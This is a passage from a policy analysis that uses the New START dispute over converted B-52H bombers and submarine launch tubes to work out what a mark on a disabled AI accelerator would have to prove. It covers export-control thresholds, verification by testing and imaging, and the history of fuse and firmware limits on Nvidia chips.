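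Russia also said it could not be sure that the other 40 bombers had been converted the same way as the one on display. This was a weaker objection, since the treaty opened every newly converted bomber to inspection for 30 days, and inspectors could look for the same missing box and capped wires each time. But they could not look everywhere, because New START allowed only ten inspections a year of one type and eight of another, and Russia had to spread them across all the American missile, submarine and bomber bases.

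### How the complaint grew

Russia at first objected in private. Scappatura and Tanter write that by February 2018 it had been seriously dissatisfied for three years, which dates the dispute to about the time of the first exhibition. In 2017, according to Podvig, the two governments considered publishing a joint statement that would set out their differences and record that they had agreed to disagree, but they did not issue one.

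New START's numerical limits took effect on 5 February 2018. That day, Russia announced that it had met them and questioned whether the United States had. It said the Americans had converted the tubes and bombers in a way that Russia could not check. It also said it did not regard conversion as a real reduction. This second complaint went beyond the treaty, which explicitly allowed each side to remove weapons from the count by converting them.

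Russia raised a separate objection about four missile silos that the United States used for training. The silos had counted under START, but the United States left them out of its New START count because they could not launch a missile. Podvig mostly sided with the Americans on this point and thought a visit could settle the question. One of the bases had already offered public tours of its silo.

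The Russian position hardened over the spring. Vladimir Ermakov, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said the two sides could discuss extending New START only when the United States had fully returned to the "spirit and the letter" of the treaty. In October, TASS (2018) reported that the ministry had responded "We cannot verify that" to new American figures showing the United States within the treaty's limits.

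The December paper presented the argument to the US Congress and described two American offers. The first was a written, cabinet-level declaration that the United States did not intend to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again. The second was a closer look at the steel plate sealing the submarine tubes. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but said they were not enough and asked for additional measures.

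Neither offer dealt with the central problem. A declaration of intent doesn't show what a bomber can do, and a later administration could change its mind. Inspecting the plate more closely would have helped Russia judge how hard it was to remove, but the tube underneath would still have been the right size for a missile.

### Did the conversions meet the treaty's terms?

The United States defended the conversions by citing the text of New START, which did not say that a conversion had to be irreversible. As long as the treaty was in force, Russia could also send inspectors to check that the tubes and bombers were still disabled. On this view, a conversion did not need to be permanent, because inspectors who returned often enough would have a good chance of noticing a reversal, and the United States would have to consider that risk before attempting one.

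Russia relied on its right to confirm the results of the conversions. It argued that a tube that could take a missile again after some work was still a launcher, and that the United States should therefore include the tubes and bombers in its totals.

Podvig initially thought that Russia "probably has a point". The treaty did not explicitly give the inspecting party a veto, but he thought the right to confirm a conversion implied that this party had to agree that the procedure worked. As far as he knew, the United States did not deny that the tube conversion was reversible. He thought it would be more appropriate to classify the tubes as non-deployed launchers, which counted toward the limit of 800. If the United States wanted them out of the count, he wrote, it should pour concrete into them or do something similar. (A reader objected that concrete would affect the submarine's buoyancy.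 Podvig replied that there was no need to fill the whole tube.)

Podvig softened this view on 18 April 2018, after a reader directed him to the protocol's list of procedures. An owner could use any of them, including removal of the gas generator. He concluded that the Russian case was "not as strong as I thought", though he still saw some merit in it. He was less concerned about the bombers from the start. He wrote that their conversion is never truly irreversible, but that both sides understood the risk and there were arguably other ways to establish that a bomber had a non-nuclear role.

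The protocol's list of conversion methods supports the US position on the tubes. If an owner could choose between shrinking a tube and removing parts from it, the negotiators must have accepted that some converted tubes would still be big enough for a missile. But Russia still had the right to confirm the result, even when the United States used a listed method. The treaty also made no provision for a demonstration that failed to convince the other side. Podvig noted that it required the owner to demonstrate the conversion, but not to do so convincingly.

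The American argument about continuing inspections weakened when the inspections stopped. The two sides suspended on-site inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For the treaty's last years, no Russian inspector could check whether a cover was still bolted down or a box still missing, whereas a shortened tube would have stayed short without inspections. Russia was partly to blame for the lack of inspections, but an assurance that depends on repeat visits ends when either side stops them.

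### What each side stood to lose

The disputed bombers and tubes came to 97 launchers, about 12 per cent of the treaty's limit of 800. Schneider (2023) argues in *The Death of the New START Treaty* that meeting Russia's demands would have forced the United States to give up several Trident submarines and most of its nuclear bombers, or to make a comparable cut in land-based missiles. This is roughly right if the United States had no room left under the limit. It would have had to retire three submarines to offset the 56 disputed tubes, and the 41 disputed bombers amounted to about three-fifths of the 66 that remained nuclear-capable.

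Schneider's estimate assumes, however, that the United States would have kept every converted item and given up working nuclear forces to make room. It could have cut up the converted bombers instead. Roughly a quarter of them were in storage, so eliminating those would have had little effect on conventional operations. The tubes would have been harder to eliminate because they were part of submarines the Navy was still using.

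Russia had no similar conversions of its own to defend. According to Scappatura and Tanter, all the Russian heavy bombers covered by the treaty remained nuclear-capable, so Russia could ask for a stricter standard for bomber conversions without any disadvantage to itself.

The War Zone suggests that Russia was also using the conversion dispute to make its own possible violations look less serious. The December 2018 paper argued that several new Russian weapons, including the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, were outside the treaty, and that American concerns about them had far less to do with the treaty than the converted bombers and tubes did.

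That is plausible, but Russia had raised the objection years before it wrote this paper, and the technical problem existed whatever its motives. Even after the complaint became public, inspections and data exchanges continued without serious difficulty, and in 2021 the two countries extended New START for five years without resolving the dispute. Russia seems to have found the conversions unsatisfactory but tolerable, at least while it had other reasons to want the treaty.

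### How easily the bombers could come back

*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US Air Force estimated it would cost around $4.5 million to restore nuclear capability to about 30 B-52Hs, or about $150,000 per aircraft. Brian Knight, an official in the Air Force's B-52 programme office, said "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy." Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, also thought it was feasible and called the converted aircraft "a hedge against future uncertainty".

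These statements support Russia's claim that the conversions were reversible. They don't show that the United States broke the treaty, or that the bombers were secretly nuclear-capable while it was in force. A bomber that isn't nuclear-capable today may soon become so again with $150,000 of work. New START's rules dealt only with a bomber's current capability, but Russia also worried that the lost capability could soon be restored.

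The estimate covers only part of what a larger nuclear bomber force would need. Each B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so increasing the nuclear-capable fleet from 46 to 76 would raise its maximum load from 920 missiles to 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter put the number of missiles assigned to these bombers at about 500, which is not enough to fill even the 46. Without more missiles, the Air Force could use the extra aircraft to spread its existing missiles across more bombers and bases, but not to launch more of them.

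Aircraft in storage would take much longer to return to service. Ten of the converted bombers were in long-term storage in the Arizona desert, and the Air Force has brought two B-52Hs back from there in the past decade. One took 19 months to restore and the other took 22. The first had never been converted and the second returned as a conventional bomber, so neither figure includes work to restore nuclear capability. Making the ten stored bombers fit to fly would probably be a bigger obstacle than replacing a switch and some connectors.

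Congress began preparing for a reversal before the treaty ended. In June 2024 the House and Senate each adopted language that would have required the Air Force to reconvert the bombers. The final law, signed that December, left the decision to the Secretary of the Air Force. If the secretary went ahead, the Air Force would have to start making the aircraft available for nuclear certification within 30 days of New START's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The law did not specify whether this included the bombers in storage, and it did not cover the submarine tubes. In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, who commanded the bomber force, said the force was ready to add capacity if the government told it to.

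In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, so it would not have given Russia any new way to check the conversions. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That month, his administration called for wider arms control talks with both Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

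The 30-day period for starting work on the bombers ran until 7 March. Scappatura and Tanter updated their paper three days after the treaty expired. They expected the 30 active aircraft to become nuclear-capable again but reported no order to begin the work. The United States no longer had any treaty obligation to leave the switches out, keep the tube covers bolted or let Russia look at either. It was also free to change the external marks. Scappatura and Tanter had warned in 2024 that the Air Force might remove the serial numbers that let outsiders identify each B-52H. By then, Russian media had already shown Tu-95MS bombers with their tail numbers blurred.

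## What would a mark on an AI chip have to prove?

The disputes over bombers and launch tubes suggest five tests for any mark on a disabled chip. No treaty lists them together. They come from the features the parties accepted and their complaints about the others.

- **Function:** the mark is part of the lost capability or a direct result of losing it.
- **Observation:** the inspecting party can confirm the mark with its own eyes or instruments.
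- **Coverage:** every unit that leaves the count has the mark.
- **Reversal:** undoing the change costs more than the owner would gain.
- **Secrecy:** checking the mark does not expose protected designs.

A mark can pass some of these tests and fail others. The fins on American B-52Hs passed on observation and coverage but failed on function, while Russia's complaint about the missing switches concerned observation. An engraving on a chip's lid would, like the fins, fail on function.

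Coverage is harder with chips because there are so many of them. The United States converted 41 B-52Hs, but an AI company might want to disable 10,000 H100 accelerators. If 1 per cent secretly kept their full capability, the company would have 100 working H100s outside the count. That is six times as many as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

The reversal test should compare the cost of restoring a disabled chip with what a hidden chip is worth to a violator. A government that wanted unmonitored chips might pay far more than the market price, because new chips would not be freely on sale under a treaty. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, for example, nobody would spend $50,000 restoring an old one if they could freely buy a new one, but such a government might.

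Secrecy also involves more parties than it did with bombers. The United States owned both its B-52Hs and the secrets of how it arms nuclear weapons. An accelerator usually belongs to a cloud company or an AI developer, while its design secrets belong to a chipmaker such as Nvidia. An inspector who opened the chip's package might learn secrets that its owner has no right to reveal. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a data centre, verified by both sides, that runs computations while keeping sensitive information private. Their proposal concerns AI development and deployment, but a similar arrangement might let inspectors compare measurements of a disabled chip with its confidential design.

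### Choosing what to count

Nobody can apply the function test until the treaty specifies which function must be removed. Under New START, the test for a bomber was whether it could use nuclear weapons. An AI chip's usefulness depends on its computing rate, the capacity and speed of its memory, and its links to other chips, and a chip can lose much of one while keeping the others.

American export rules already define these quantities separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, requires exporters to state four of them for each product sent to China under its new policy:

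- total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing rate;
- the amount of memory inside the package;
- the speed at which data moves between the chip and all its memory, wherever that memory sits;
- the speed of all the chip's other connections, in both directions, except those to chips in the same package.

A treaty that used several measures would also have to say how they combine. If a chip counts only when it exceeds both a limit on computing rate and a limit on links, the owner can take it out of the count by bringing either one under its limit. If exceeding one limit is enough for it to count, the owner has to bring both under.

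In October 2022 the United States restricted only those chips that exceeded limits on both computing rate and link speed. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, keeping the H100's computing rate for AI work but cutting the speed of its dedicated links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and built R1 on top of V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in their draft treaty. The United States dropped the link-speed requirement in October 2023, when it replaced its criteria with the simpler ones in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

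Under the January 2026 rule, by contrast, an exporter can get case-by-case review for a sale to China only if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Otherwise, the presumption remains that the government will refuse.

The H800 kept almost half of the H100's link speed, so it does not prove that cutting links is useless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a much deeper cut, in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. Text needs little of that connection, since a thousand words take up only a few kilobytes. But in a common method of shared training, each group of chips must also send out its corrections to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per exchange, which would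 take more than two minutes at one gigabyte a second.

This scheme limits the group's outside connection and leaves the individual chips unaltered. A treaty that counted links would therefore have to specify whether it was counting chips or installations. Scher and Thiergart also warn that, as distributed training methods improve, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together.

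Any performance measure a treaty uses will become outdated. The United States, for example, once rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". By 2006, ordinary processors had become so good at short, simple operations that this formula could overstate a system's scientific computing ability by up to a factor of two, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers.

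Better training methods can also make up for a chip's lost computing rate, a problem that bombers never had. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a chip cut to 30 per cent of its original computing rate would contribute as much towards a given capability after about 13 months as the full chip had at the start, even if nobody had touched it and its mark was intact. The draft treaty's restrictions on AI research aim to slow this progress, but a treaty without them would have to lower its thresholds regularly.

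### Taking an H100 below the threshold

Computing rate is the easiest of these quantities to put into a rule, and TPP is an obvious measure to borrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

Most of an accelerator's work consists of multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations. By that count, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. If the two figures differed, the higher one would apply.

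The H100 has 132 active computing blocks, each contributing about 120 to the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The main American threshold is a TPP of 4,800. To bring an H100 just below it, to about 4,797, its owner would have to switch off 92 blocks and leave 40 working.

This leaves so little margin that raising the clock speed by 0.1 per cent would put the chip back over 4,800. A treaty would have to cap the clock speed as well as the number of blocks, or set the number of blocks low enough to allow for a faster clock.

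The chip would still be under American controls with a TPP just below 4,800, because the rule also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the computing die in square millimetres. This stops designers from escaping the threshold by using several small, fast chips instead of one large one. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density with 40 blocks working is about 5.9. Data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 are controlled if their density is 1.6 or more. To get below all the thresholds for computing chips, the owner would have to go down to 20 blocks, with a TPP just under 2,400.

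The United States changed its chip controls again in November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the 4,800 threshold. But the new rule also requires exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre that they know will give companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

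That total equals about 760 full H100s, or 2,500 H100s with 40 working blocks each. Adding up TPP gives an owner partial credit for a partial cut, whereas a per-chip threshold gives no credit for a chip with 41 working blocks and full credit for one with 40. A treaty that added up TPP could also tolerate small errors, since a chip with one block too many would add only 120 to the total.

The export rule takes a chip's computing rate from the highest figure its manufacturer advertises. This works for new products, but a treaty could not rely on it for an H100 whose owner has switched off 92 blocks, because the manufacturer advertises no figure for the altered chip. The inspecting party would need another way to establish the chip's maximum rate.

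### What the H20 kept

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 2,370, which is 15 per cent of the H100's and just below the level at which the density rules would have applied. But its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and its dedicated links are equally fast.

| | H100 | H100 with 40 blocks | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 4,797 | 2,370 |
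| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Dedicated links (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The H20 is valuable because running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. To produce each token, the chip must read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either an H100 or an H20. Dividing a chip's memory speed by 70 gigabytes gives the most tokens a second it can produce for a single user, which is about 48 on an H100 and 57 on an H20. At that speed the H20 uses less than 3 per cent of its computing rate.

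The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. An H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous users and an H100 at about 295. These figures are upper limits because they ignore the memory needed for each user's conversation, but they show why a large cut in computing rate can have little effect on one kind of work and a large effect on another.

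An H100 with only 40 working blocks would resemble the H20. If those blocks could still read memory at full speed, a single user would notice no difference from a complete H100.

Training slows much more. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a thousand H20s would need about 66 days to train a 70-billion-parameter model that a thousand H100s could train in ten. The H20s could still do the job, and an owner with 6,700 of them could match the thousand H100s. Scher and Thiergart list chips that can only run finished models among the verification tools that need early development, and the H20 is far from being such a chip.

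The American government soon decided that computing rate was too narrow a measure for its purposes. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. It began granting licences later that year.

Whether an H20 should count depends on the treaty's purpose. The draft by Scher and colleagues is mainly meant to stop large training runs, and a state with that aim might accept a chip that runs existing models well but trains new ones slowly. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expresses concern about both training and running models that could support military and intelligence work. Under a treaty based on that concern, a mark would have to show much more than a low computing rate.

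### Why a slow result proves little

Timing a demanding program on a disabled chip seems the simplest check, but it shows only the minimum the chip can do. If the chip performs 900 trillion operations a second, the owner's claim to have disabled it is false. A result of 250 trillion has several possible explanations. Some of the chip's blocks may be permanently dead, the owner may have lowered the clock speed for the day, the test program may suit the chip badly, or the firmware may limit the chip until someone enters a password. Volkswagen used the same kind of trick in diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

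A test therefore shows the minimum a chip can do, but the inspecting party needs to know the maximum. Tests of memory and links have the same problem. An inspector who stores 80 gigabytes on a chip and reads it all back has shown that the chip has at least that much memory, but a chip that reports only 40 may have more that its firmware is hiding.

A slow result might tell inspectors little. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a chip has hidden capability. If such a chip would always fake a slow result, seeing one leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the faking failed one time in five, a slow result would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent. In both cases, a fast result would show that the chip has hidden capability.

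The United States already relies on tests to confirm maximums. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory must confirm that the four quantities for each shipment to China are "at or below" what the exporter declared. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample it chooses.

This is more reliable than for disabled chips, because the products must also be on sale in the United States. The laboratory can compare the shipment with ordinary units of the same model, and the exporter has to explain any change in specifications since the launch. If Nvidia hid extra speed in a product, it would also have to hide it from its American customers. An owner that disabled its own chips would have a strong reason to make the chips look slow, and no outside customers who might discover their real speed.

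Physical measurements can set a maximum, which a speed test can't. The bureau's 2025 rule presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted unless someone shows otherwise. One way to do that is to estimate the chip's number of transistors, the switches in its circuits. The factory multiplies the area of the die by the greatest number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. The result may be well above the true number but can't be below it, so a result under 30 billion shows that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule sets higher limits, rising to 40 billion from 2029, for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

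This method works for a small chip but not for a large one with disabled parts. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and all of them are still there when 92 of its blocks are disabled. The inspecting party would need evidence about the disabled circuits to set a lower maximum.

Speed tests would still help catch careless cheating. A single fast chip disproves the owner's claim about that chip and casts doubt on the rest of the batch. Inspectors could make slow results somewhat more informative by supplying their own test programs, power and cooling. This would rule out some innocent explanations for the slowness, but not a hidden lock.

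### How many chips could come back

A mark that passes the other tests must also be judged by how quickly the owner could undo it. Scher and colleagues discuss this in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. They suggest that breakout might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft accepts a shorter time so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to compensate.

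A disabled stock shortens breakout too, by an amount that a simple model can estimate:

chips restored = the smaller of (disabled stock) and (chips restored per day × days before others respond)

Suppose, for illustration, that an owner has disabled 10,000 H100s and starts restoring them, and that other states take 60 days to notice, agree on what to do and stop the restoration. The table shows three restoration rates. The last column assumes that disabled chips can do no training, and that each chip joins a shared training run on the day it is restored and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate used earlier.

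| Chips restored per day | Restored after 60 days | Operations completed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 50 | 3,000 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 500 | 10,000 (after 20 days) | 4 × 10²⁵ |

An owner who restored 50 chips a day for 60 days could complete almost eight times the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty would allow in a training run. To keep the total below that limit over the same period, the mark would have to limit restoration to about six chips a day. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since real chips do not share work perfectly and new ones take time to install.

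Response time has a larger effect than the formula shows, because a faster response leaves the owner with fewer chips and less time to use them. If the owner restores 50 chips a day, cutting the response time from 60 days to 30 halves the number restored and reduces the operations completed by about three-quarters, to 2 × 10²⁴.

The restoration rate depends on both the mark and the owner's preparations. One depot working on one B-1 at a time could have restored about five in 60 days, and four depots could have restored about 20. A state planning to break an AI treaty could train technicians and buy equipment in advance, and the 60 days would begin only when it restored the first chip. If one password unlocked every chip, the whole stock could return almost at once.

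A treaty could also limit the disabled stock directly, as START did with its ceiling of 75 converted and training bombers. If the cap were 500 disabled H100s, restoring them all instantly would allow about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, which is above the draft treaty's limit. A cap alone would have to be below 200 chips to prevent a prohibited run in that time.

The gain would be smaller for chips that the owner had only partly disabled. Restoring 3,000 H100s from 40 blocks to 132 would add the equivalent of about 2,100 complete chips, since 40 blocks on each chip were already available.

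All these estimates depend on other states noticing the restoration and acting on it. If inspections lapsed, as they did under New START, and other states had no other way to detect the work, there would be no limit on how long they might take to respond. Even an owner restoring only two chips a day would then have all 10,000 back in less than 14 years.

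## Can blown fuses or locked firmware show that capability is gone?

Chipmakers already disable parts of the accelerators they sell, usually with fuses, so disabling an H100 this way would follow an established practice. A blown fuse is very hard to repair, but the circuit it controls usually stays intact. In 2026 independent engineers restored much of the computing power and memory that Nvidia had fused off in one of its products. Firmware and driver limits have been even less durable. Nvidia's best-known limit lasted about 14 months, and within weeks of its launch Nvidia accidentally released software that partly removed it.

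### How a fuse works

An electronic fuse is a narrow conducting strip between two larger contacts. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, describe an early version made of silicon coated with a cobalt compound. The strip is about 1.2 thousandths of a millimetre long. A current of up to 10 milliamps, lasting a fifth of a millisecond, heats it to roughly 850°C and drives the cobalt atoms towards one end. This raises the strip's resistance from about 120 ohms to a few million.

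Restoring a blown fuse would mean putting the cobalt back. Reading the fuse cannot do that by accident, because the blown strip carries too little current. *eFuse*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, reports that blown fuses stay stable for the expected life of a chip.

Older fuses were metal links that the factory evaporated with a laser before packaging the chip. A manufacturer can blow an electronic fuse after packaging, which makes it possible in principle to disable an accelerator that has already been used.

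In most designs, a fuse only stores information. When the chip powers up, a sensing circuit measures the resistance of each fuse and turns it into a 0 or a 1. The chip copies these values into registers, small stores that its other circuits read while it runs. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes a block of about 4,000 fuses, each of which takes 20 millionths of a second to program. If an H100 had one such fuse for each computing block, switching off 92 blocks would take about two milliseconds. Almost all the cost of the conversion would come from handling the chips and proving that the change had worked.

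### Blocks that are already off

Every H100 leaves the factory with some circuits disabled. The full design has 144 computing blocks, according to NVIDIA (2022), but the module for large servers has 132 active and the version on a standard expansion card has 114. Both versions use only five of the six positions for memory stacks.

A die as large as the H100's is hard to make without flaws. Nvidia sells it with 12 blocks switched off, so it can use dies with up to 12 faulty blocks. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, explains that manufacturers also switch off working circuits to sell the same die as both a cheap product and an expensive one.

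An inspector therefore cannot assume that a disabled block is broken. On a chip converted under a treaty, the disabled blocks would almost certainly still work, since the owner was using them until the conversion. Anyone who lifted the restriction would get all of them back.

### Broken wires, stored settings and replaceable code

Suppose an H100 has only 40 working blocks. The other 92 might be off because a fuse has cut something they need, a fuse has stored an instruction to keep them off, or the firmware disables them. In all three cases, the chip would look the same from outside and give the same result in a speed test.

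A **cutting fuse** carries a chip block's power or a signal the block depends on, so once the fuse has blown, no software can make the block work. This is the closest equivalent to the wall in the B-1's weapons bay, which left no room for a long-range cruise missile.

Cutting a block's power this way would be difficult, though. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about 5 watts for each active block. At around one volt, that is a current of 5 amps, 500 times the current that blew the fuse Kothandaraman and colleagues described. Designers would need a much larger structure to cut the power, or they could cut a thin control wire instead, such as the one that carries the block's clock signal. The arithmetic circuits would remain intact, but to use them, someone would have to repair or bypass that microscopic wire inside the die.

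A **setting fuse** stores a bit, and separate logic reads the bit and keeps a block of the chip off. Blowing the fuse is permanent, but the logic may have flaws, and if someone gets the chip to ignore the bit, the block works again with the fuse still blown. The converted B-52H had a similar weakness, since it could still carry the weapon.

A **firmware limit** uses the manufacturer's code, rather than a blown fuse, to slow the chip or hide some of its parts. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed, and some also refuse to go back to older versions. These features stop an owner from simply installing different code, although physical attacks have made some devices accept unauthorised firmware.

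Locked firmware does not stop the manufacturer from restoring a chip's capability. If American companies disabled their H100s with firmware, China would have to trust Nvidia, another American company, never to sign a version that re-enabled them. The US government might also order Nvidia to sign one.

| | Cutting fuse | Setting fuse | Firmware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the block off | A broken connection | Logic that obeys a stored bit | Code the manufacturer can replace |
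| Functionally related in SALT II's sense | Yes | Only if nothing can make the logic disregard the bit | No |
| What electronic readout shows | The fuse's reported value and a block that does not respond | The fuse's reported value | The reported firmware version |
| What laboratory imaging shows | The broken link and the wire it interrupts | The broken link, but not whether the logic always obeys it | Nothing |

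None of these would have satisfied SALT II in full, because a satellite cannot see any of them.

### What inspectors could see

Electronic readout is quick and leaves the chip unharmed. It could also establish the chip's maximum capability, which a speed test cannot. If only 40 blocks are switched on, for example, the chip can do no more than 40 blocks' work. But the chip's own circuits and firmware produce the readout. A tampered chip might report its old fuse settings while running with new ones, so inspectors would need some reason to trust the report.

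A laboratory can look at the fuse directly. Kothandaraman and colleagues photographed blown fuses with an electron microscope and could see where the cobalt had gone. Outsiders can also find and study fuses in a finished commercial chip. Gibb (2015), of the chip analysis company TechInsights, describes the company's examination of metal fuses made by Intel and TSMC.

Inspectors need to know what they are looking for. Some chips use anti-fuses, which, unlike fuses, drop in resistance when programmed (Choe, 2018). A picture of a blown fuse also does not show what the fuse controls. Inspectors could compare a disabled H100 with an ordinary one to look for extra blown fuses, but they would need design information from Nvidia or a long reverse-engineering project to learn how the chip responds to those fuses.

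Imaging at this scale also destroys the chip, because the laboratory has to strip away the package and layers of wiring. Inspectors could image only a sample and would have to rely on other evidence for the chips the owner kept.

### What happened to limits on commercial chips

Chipmakers have sold many products with capability switched off, and some buyers have tried hard to restore it. These cases show how long different kinds of restriction have lasted, though none was designed to satisfy an arms inspector.

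| Product | What was limited | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 30 graphics cards, 2021 | Ethereum mining, to about half speed | Driver and firmware | Partly lifted within three weeks; fully lifted on most models after about 14 months |
| Nvidia CMP 170HX mining card, 2021 | Memory, computing blocks, some arithmetic and the link to the host computer | Mainly fuses | Largely lifted after about five years |
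| AMD Phenom II processors, 2009 | One or two of four cores | Factory settings | Lifted the same year on some chips |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | Links between chips | Not public | No well-documented reversal |

In early 2021 people were buying up graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which paid them for doing large numbers of calculations. In response, Nvidia announced that software for its new RTX 3060 card would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by around 50 per cent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limit.

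The card went on sale on 25 February. By mid-March Nvidia had released a driver for developers that left out part of the limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the signature checks did not block the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia product. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already in circulation and had no expiry date. Some other checks in the driver still worked, so the limit remained for some users.

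Nvidia put revised versions of the limiter on most of its other cards in the series. By August 2021, outside programmers had restored about 70 per cent of full mining speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions users of other cards who saw no improvement. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon reached 90 per cent of full speed on the two remaining models.

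That October, Nvidia itself removed the limiter in an ordinary driver update. It did not mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Ethereum had just stopped using mining, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to restrict it. A government could likewise lose interest in a treaty limit, and if the limit were in firmware, lifting it might take only one update.

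Nvidia also labeled newly made limited cards "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Like the B-52H's fins, the label had no connection to what the hardware could do, and after May 2022 a card with an LHR label could mine at full speed.

Nvidia sold CMP cards only for cryptocurrency mining. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, uses the same die as the A100, the accelerator that preceded the H100. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Crypto Mining Processor 170HX Card Spotted with 164 MH/s Hash Rate* (2021) lists 8 gigabytes of memory and a deliberately slowed link to the host computer. The die has 128 computing blocks, of which the A100 uses 108 and the mining card uses 70.

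Nvidia used fuses on its CMP 170HX mining card to restrict the multiply-add instructions that AI and scientific programs depend on, according to Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (2024). KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, puts the card's rate for one common type of 32-bit arithmetic at 2 per cent of the A100's. The card could still do the mining it was sold for, which depends mostly on memory speed. An owner disabling accelerators for a treaty would want much the same result, a chip that remains useful for one kind of work but is nearly useless for another.

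The restrictions held for almost five years. In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a way to lift them with software alone, and by that summer other people had a tool that did so. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*, the tool unlocked up to 64 gigabytes of memory on some 8-gigabyte cards and 80 gigabytes on some 10-gigabyte ones. A user of Nvidia's developer forum rented eight unlocked cards in July and posted measurements in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card performed about 163 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little over half the A100's peak of 312 trillion.

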